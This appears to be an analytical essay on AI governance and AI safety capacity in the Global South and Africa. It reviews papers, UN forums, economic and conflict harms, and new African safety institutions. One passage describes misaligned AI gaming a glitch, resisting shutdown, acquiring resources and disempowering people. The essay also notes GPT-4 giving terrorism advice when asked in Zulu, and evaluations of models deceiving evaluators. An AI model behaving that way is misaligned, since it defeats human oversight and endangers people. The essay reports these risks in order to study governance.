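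These are successes, but in both cases developing countries won more freedom from a rule rather than persuading rich countries to accept a stricter safety rule. They also had leverage because the WTO and the climate talks work largely by consensus, whereas a US company does not need Kenya's consent to start a training run.

The authors recognise the first problem. They fear a narrative that highly capable AI is essential for development. Governments that believed this might support weaker international rules, stop enforcing data protection law against AI companies and keep labour standards low for data workers. The paper proposes including Global South countries in AI negotiations from the start and giving their officials a full picture of the risks, for example at training conferences.

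### The Geneva meeting

The UN has since provided a partial test. Its General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all governments and for companies, academics and civil society. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs, and the second is due in New York in May 2027. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* has all 193 UN members at the table, which is hard to square with that count.)

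Governments there talked about development. In May, at a preparatory session on safety and human rights, Uruguay had spoken for the G77, a large coalition of developing countries, and insisted that every discussion keep "a clear and explicit development orientation" (*Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*, 2026). The South Centre called AI "first and foremost a development issue" for the Global South in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told delegates that AI could "compress decades of development into years", according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, though he wanted safety testing first.

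This is only part of the narrative that Abungu and colleagues feared. A government can want more computing power, data and skills, or AI that diagnoses crop disease, without wanting weak safety rules or a system that outperforms the best humans at everything important. The more visible risk in Geneva was that catastrophe would get little attention. A UN scientific panel had warned in June that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", and safety was one of the Dialogue's four themes. But preventing a catastrophe is not among the co-chairs' four areas of convergence, which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the need for cooperation.

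The evidence on Global South influence is mixed. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, report that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, so these regions clearly helped to set the agenda. Aneja and Gupta also criticise the Dialogue for treating greater access to AI as desirable in itself, and note that it has no power to create enforceable commitments. The United States stayed away or at the margins. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, it had been alone in pushing back at the launch of the Dialogue, while China and the G77 backed the forum. Global South countries have not yet shaped a rule that binds a frontier developer, and the United States, which has the largest training sites, does not accept the forum's purpose.

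### How much of this concerns Africa

Most of the paper's evidence is about India and Singapore. Its examples of supercomputers, gigawatt plans and a climate precedent come from India, which ranks second in the world for AI talent in an index the paper cites. Singapore ranks third overall in the same index. The paper gives the ranks of South Africa (55th), Nigeria (60th) and Kenya (62nd and last) only in a footnote. Abungu later stopped counting Singapore, a rich city-state, as Global South, and without it the argument about fine-tuning would depend mostly on India.

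The only African examples in the argument are data workers in Kenya and Uganda, some data centres in South Africa and the fight over patents. The patent example is the strongest, because African governments led that fight and won. For a country like Kenya, joint diplomacy therefore looks like a much more realistic source of influence than computing power.

### Would a few leading countries be enough?

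Many policymakers in developed countries would rather negotiate in small groups. Adan's post on GovAI's blog, *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, sets out their reasons. Smaller groups agree faster. Most of the risk comes from the few countries that host leading AI companies, so an agreement among them may remove most of it. Rules that start in a small group can also spread, as the EU's data protection law did. A minimum tax on companies spread from talks in the OECD and G20 to more than 130 countries.

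Adan answers that AI capabilities spread over time as development gets cheaper, so an agreement among a few countries will eventually fail unless others join. Countries are more likely to keep rules they helped to write, whereas early agreements can lock in terms that latecomers reject. She cites two failed treaties, one on investment and one on counterfeit goods, whose exclusive negotiations seem to have caused mistrust. Excluded countries may also join rival coalitions, particularly ones led by China. She adds that these countries have useful expertise, and that it is wrong to leave most of the world out of decisions that affect it. The post gives her own views, not GovAI's, and isn't independent support for the 2023 paper, which she co-wrote.

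Which side is right depends on the danger. If the main worry is a single enormous training run, the small-group view has become stronger since 2023, because a gigawatt site is expensive, easy to see from space and so far almost always in the United States. But Adan's best example is software for designing biological molecules, which needs comparatively little computing power. If one country fails to stop the publication of a tool that helps people build biological weapons, every other country is exposed, and an agreement between the United States and China would do little about that.

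## The case from 2024 to 2026: harms to Global South countries and African AI safety capacity

In 2023, Abungu and colleagues examined what Global South countries could do about dangerous AI. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) then considered how such AI could harm those countries in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. They argue that advanced AI could do unusual damage where institutions are weak, wars are frequent or the economy depends on cheap labour. Marie Victoire Iradukunda, a former ILINA research fellow, and Abungu were the lead authors. The other three authors work at CIGI, GovAI and ILINA.

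In 2024, the authors defined "highly capable AI" as systems that perform economically valuable tasks at or above human level, and they expected it within five to ten years. The 2023 definition was stricter because it required planning and autonomy, which the authors now only expected such systems to have. The 2024 definition doesn't specify how many tasks a system must perform, so people could reasonably disagree about whether highly capable AI has already arrived. "Global South" now excluded Singapore, along with China, Hong Kong and Macau.

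### Cheap labour and lost exports

Many Global South countries have tried to grow by exporting labour-intensive goods and services, because their wages are low. The CIGI paper describes how AI could undo this. Companies that moved office work such as telemarketing and IT services abroad to save on wages could bring it home and have AI do it. If robots become good enough at manual work, factories could follow. The exporting countries would lose income, and their terms of trade (the price of what they sell abroad relative to what they buy) would get worse. The countries that build AI would keep most of the productivity gains, so the gap would widen and poorer countries would become more dependent on richer ones.

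As an invented example, take a call centre in Nairobi that charges foreign clients $8 an hour, in a country that imports a medicine at $40 a box. Five hours of work pay for one box. An AI system then offers the same service for $4 and the call centre matches the price. The terms of trade fall from

$$\frac{8}{40}=0.2 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{4}{40}=0.1,$$

and a box now takes ten hours of work. If the call centre refuses to match the price, it loses the contract. But AI might also make the medicine cheaper to produce. At $20 a box the ratio would be 0.2 again, and the authors do not consider this possibility.

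Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) supports most of this argument. Its researchers agree that automation in rich countries threatens poorer countries' low-wage advantage. They think AI also threatens call centres, data entry and basic coding, which some economists had hoped would replace factories as a route to growth. But they think growth through manufacturing was already getting harder before AI. Between 1990 and 2018, manufacturers in poorer countries caught up mainly in enclaves of formal firms, and in many countries workers who left farming went into informal services. So some of the loss that the CIGI paper attributes to AI would probably have happened without it.

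Rethink Priorities also discusses AI's potential benefits, which the CIGI paper mostly leaves out. Neglected tropical diseases make up roughly 12% of the global disease burden but get less than 1% of research spending, and AI could speed up the search for treatments. Better forecasts could help farmers, since weather services by text message have raised yields by up to 66% in sub-Saharan Africa. But the researchers doubt that such gains would help poor countries catch up. They cite the East African mobile-money service M-Pesa, which reduced poverty, though the evidence that it increased productivity growth is much weaker.

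The size of the economic harm is unknown. The economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Rethink Priorities cites, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity by only 0.71% to 1.1% over a decade, against 7% or more in optimistic forecasts. Even if gains are that small, call centres can still lose contracts to software that is only slightly cheaper than their staff, and such software creates little new wealth to share. Neither text measures how much work has returned to rich countries. Rethink Priorities also excludes superintelligence, so it tests the chain only for weaker AI.

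### War, repression and manipulation

The second harm is more damaging armed conflict. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020 and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Abungu and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons let small groups attack on a large scale and make war easier to start, because leaders risk fewer of their own soldiers. An error in one automated system could set off a rapid exchange of strikes. Highly capable AI might also guide untrained people through making a biological weapon.

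The authors answer the objection that armed groups in poor countries lack the computers and experts by pointing out that foreign powers and smugglers supply weapons, and that fighters can adapt commercial drones. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates all face accusations of supplying weapons in Sudan. This answer is convincing about drones, but a drone that picks its own targets does not need human-level AI, so much of this harm could come without the technology the paper is about. The danger from biological weapons depends far more on human-level AI.

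The authors argue that AI could strengthen authoritarian rule. By about 1980, some 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule. Many Global South countries still have corrupt courts, underfunded civil society groups and unenforced data protection laws. AI agents could watch dissidents continuously at little cost. They could also make a regime last longer, because soldiers and police officers sometimes refuse orders or overthrow the ruler, and a controllable AI system would do neither. Rethink Priorities adds that rulers have historically improved institutions partly because they needed productive workers, and automation reduces that need.

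These mechanisms are better arguments than the historical one. The authors call it "infinitely likely" that officials will feel emboldened to copy repressive predecessors, but they also describe a wave of democratisation since the 1970s.

The fourth harm is manipulation. An AI system that knows a lot about its user and talks naturally can come to seem like a friend, whose suggestions people follow. The authors think Global South users are more exposed because they trust AI more and have less schooling. One international study found higher trust in Brazil, India and South Africa than in rich countries. The paper gives adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa in 2020 as 66%, against 89% worldwide.

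The evidence for this extra exposure is thin. On schooling, the authors rely mainly on research about who believes misinformation, and they suggest that the same "could largely be true" of manipulation. But a false health claim on social media is the same for every reader, while an AI system can adapt to each user, including educated ones. The trust figures are also hard to interpret, because around two-thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" refers to, according to a survey based on 3,095 interviews and reported in the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026).

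### Western values and misaligned goals

Language models learn mostly from the internet, which over-represents rich Western countries. Developers then adjust the models with human feedback, or with feedback from another AI that follows written principles, and both kinds of feedback reflect the culture of whoever supplied the judgements. Abungu and colleagues fear that if governments and businesses adopt such systems widely, people in the Global South will have to live with Western norms and may absorb them.

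They doubt that training a model further on local data would help, because its foundations would stay the same. But they also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than GPT-3, a change attributed there to human feedback. Different feedback could presumably make a model less secular, which slightly weakens their argument. Their reply to people who hope AI will save endangered languages is better. They point out that a language can survive while its speakers' culture remains subordinate.

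The last harm is catastrophe from misaligned AI. Developers cannot specify exactly what they want, and human raters sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, so a system may learn goals nobody intended. A program that wins a game by exploiting a glitch is a harmless example. A highly capable system might resist shutdown, acquire resources and eventually disempower people, causing mass death or human extinction.

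Here the authors argue that it would be especially unjust for people in the Global South to die from a technology that others built and mostly profited from. They add that extinction would violate the care for future generations found in many communities' traditions, citing one example from southern Africa. This is a fair moral complaint, but the authors name no vulnerability specific to the Global South, and the complaint does not show that these countries face a greater risk of catastrophe than anyone else.

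The authors expect little from domestic regulation, since users can get around a block with a VPN and the relevant data centres may be abroad. While highly capable AI is still in development, they want governments to appoint expert groups specifically on it, address its risks in national and regional policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. They also want researchers and civil society groups to add pressure. The paper is vague about what a coalition could offer or threaten.

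### Two plans for African expertise

In May 2025 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published a more practical proposal, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025), addressed to the new Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, had initiated the Council, and a summit in Kigali had endorsed it that April. The Council's agenda was still undefined, but the authors expected it to favour innovation over regulation.

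They want the Council to convene a temporary working group of existing African experts straight away. The group would agree a regional position on AI risks and represent the Council in international forums. The Council would then set up a permanent task force to check that AI models in use meet safety standards and to study how risks appear in particular countries. As countries build their own safety units, the task force would gradually become a place for them to share knowledge. They argue that starting regionally is faster because building national AI governance can take two years or more.

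The authors suggest building on existing hubs, naming Action Lab Africa, the Wits MIND Institute and the ILINA Program. Abungu coordinates ILINA, so he has an interest in the advice. The authors also describe Africa as excluded from the international network of AI safety institutes, but Kenya takes part.

That August, Abungu and 24 others also published a much broader paper, *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025). It counts deepfakes in elections, mobile-money fraud, biased software, lost jobs, water use and electronic waste as safety problems. It distinguishes immediate risks from remote, potentially catastrophic ones, but nearly all its examples are immediate. The section with "loss of control" in its heading covers drones, private military contractors and terrorist groups, not misaligned AI.

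Two figures give some idea of what Africa could lose economically. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, according to an industry association, and outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy, well under 1% of its GDP. For a country like Ghana, the bigger loss may be future jobs that are never created.

The paper's best-known figure is that only 11 of 41 African countries, or 26.8%, showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. The threshold for counting as activity was low. Kenya was the only country with evidence in all three categories, and part of that evidence was an official plan recommending that another plan be developed. The data end in November 2023, before South Africa published its draft AI policy framework. The paper proposes five measures.

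| Measure | Who would act | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights approach | Governments and policymakers | Write legal safeguards and involve affected communities |
| African AI safety institute | A new centre, with universities, regulators and civil society | Test African models, research risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models |
| Public AI literacy | Schools, universities and civil society groups | Teach people what AI is and how to recognise false content |
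| Early warning system | No operator named | Detect deepfakes and disinformation, with tests in at least 25 African languages |
| Annual forum | African Union Commission, for at least ten years | Report on incidents, draft model rules and negotiate jointly with technology companies |

The forum is the easiest to start, since the African Union's AI strategy already calls for an annual conference on AI safety. The institute would be harder to start because Africa hosts less than 1% of the world's supercomputers, which the authors acknowledge makes it difficult to evaluate frontier models.

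### What exists so far

On 17 September 2025, Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) repeated that the continent had no dedicated AI safety centre. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which comes close to being one, launched on 28 September, according to TechAfrica News' *University of Cape Town Launches Landmark African Hub for AI Safety* (2025). The University of Cape Town runs the hub with the Global Center on AI Governance. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, who both helped write the agenda paper, lead it.

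The hub does research and training, and one major project works with community groups to record the harms AI does to women and girls. It is a university laboratory, so it cannot order a company to hand over a model. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund it, according to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025). This leaves the hub exposed to budget decisions in Ottawa and London, which is awkward for a plan to build "sovereign" expertise, though it does not make the research less African.

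In February 2026, fifteen organisations from Africa, India, Latin America and elsewhere launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. That month Shock also announced an African Compute Initiative to share advanced chips with researchers at African universities, according to Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). This could ease the shortage of computing power, though a shared university cluster falls far short of what the largest evaluations need. The Rwandan agency described in Whitehead's *Rwanda Approves National AI Agency* (2026) is a general AI institution, not a safety institute.

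The newest centre is in Eswatini, where the standards authority and a company called AICE Africa launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence on 27 October, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026). The centre will begin by modernising the standards authority. Its laboratory for testing AI systems is still a proposal, and it cannot certify systems until it has validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

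None of these is the regional task force or the continental institute. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (July 2026), Orembo was still calling for an institute under the African Union.

### Present harms and catastrophic risk

Critics of research on catastrophic risk dispute what such institutions should work on. In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, a guest essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon, Singh and Vale argue that present and near-future harms to the Global South deserve more concern than superintelligence. They cite autonomous weapons in Libya, chatbots that threaten call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and the mining AI requires and the waste it produces. They think researchers neglect these harms because a machine uprising is more exciting to study and does not require anyone to confront global inequality.

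The CIGI paper covers the first two of these as well, though not the environmental harm, so the two sides agree on a good deal. Abungu and his co-authors accept that current AI could already cause versions of the harms they describe. His first AI article was about discrimination by software already in use, and the agenda paper he co-signed covers electronic waste at length. (With 25 authors, it is weak evidence of what Abungu himself would put first.)

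Singh and Vale go further and claim that present harms equal the predicted catastrophes in magnitude and moral significance. This is hard to accept, because extinction would kill everyone in the Global South too. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction would mean 1.5 million expected deaths among Africa's roughly 1.5 billion people alone. But nobody knows the real probability, and the calculation doesn't account for whether an African government could reduce it. Singh and Vale are more convincing when they argue that money and researchers are limited and that people are suffering from AI now.

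Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa accepts that the dangers of frontier models "deserve serious attention", but she objects to what safety institutes measure. They test what a model can do, such as help to make a weapon or deceive its evaluators. Many African harms arise only once an institution uses a system, as when a credit score excludes informal workers or a welfare program offers no appeal. A model can pass every frontier test and still cause these harms. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, made a similar argument at a February 2026 roundtable that Michelle Malonza, a co-author of the 2023 paper, helped to moderate. According to Digital Watch, he was content for some scientists to study rogue AI, but said that the real existential threats Africa faced were to democracy, social harmony and human agency.

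Wiaterek and colleagues wrote before Orembo, but they offer a good partial answer to her. They note that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when users asked in Zulu. Frontier tests are meant to detect this sort of dangerous capability, but a test in English alone would miss it. An African institute that tested models in African languages would therefore serve both sides of the dispute.

However, it would not find the unfair credit score. That requires lawyers and statisticians more than people skilled at tricking chatbots. It also requires records and enforcement powers, which Abungu found largely missing in a survey of five countries.

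Abungu and his co-authors have not said how to divide a small budget between these jobs. The CIGI paper does not rank its six harms or estimate how likely they are. It calls for expert groups on highly capable AI, but also notes that Global South countries are short of AI experts. An institute with ten researchers might sensibly leave most work on misalignment to the companies and foreign institutes that already do it, and concentrate on languages and uses that nobody else will test. But Wiaterek and colleagues warn that countries outside the international discussions will not receive crucial information about risks, so at least one or two of the ten would need to know enough about misalignment to take part in those discussions.
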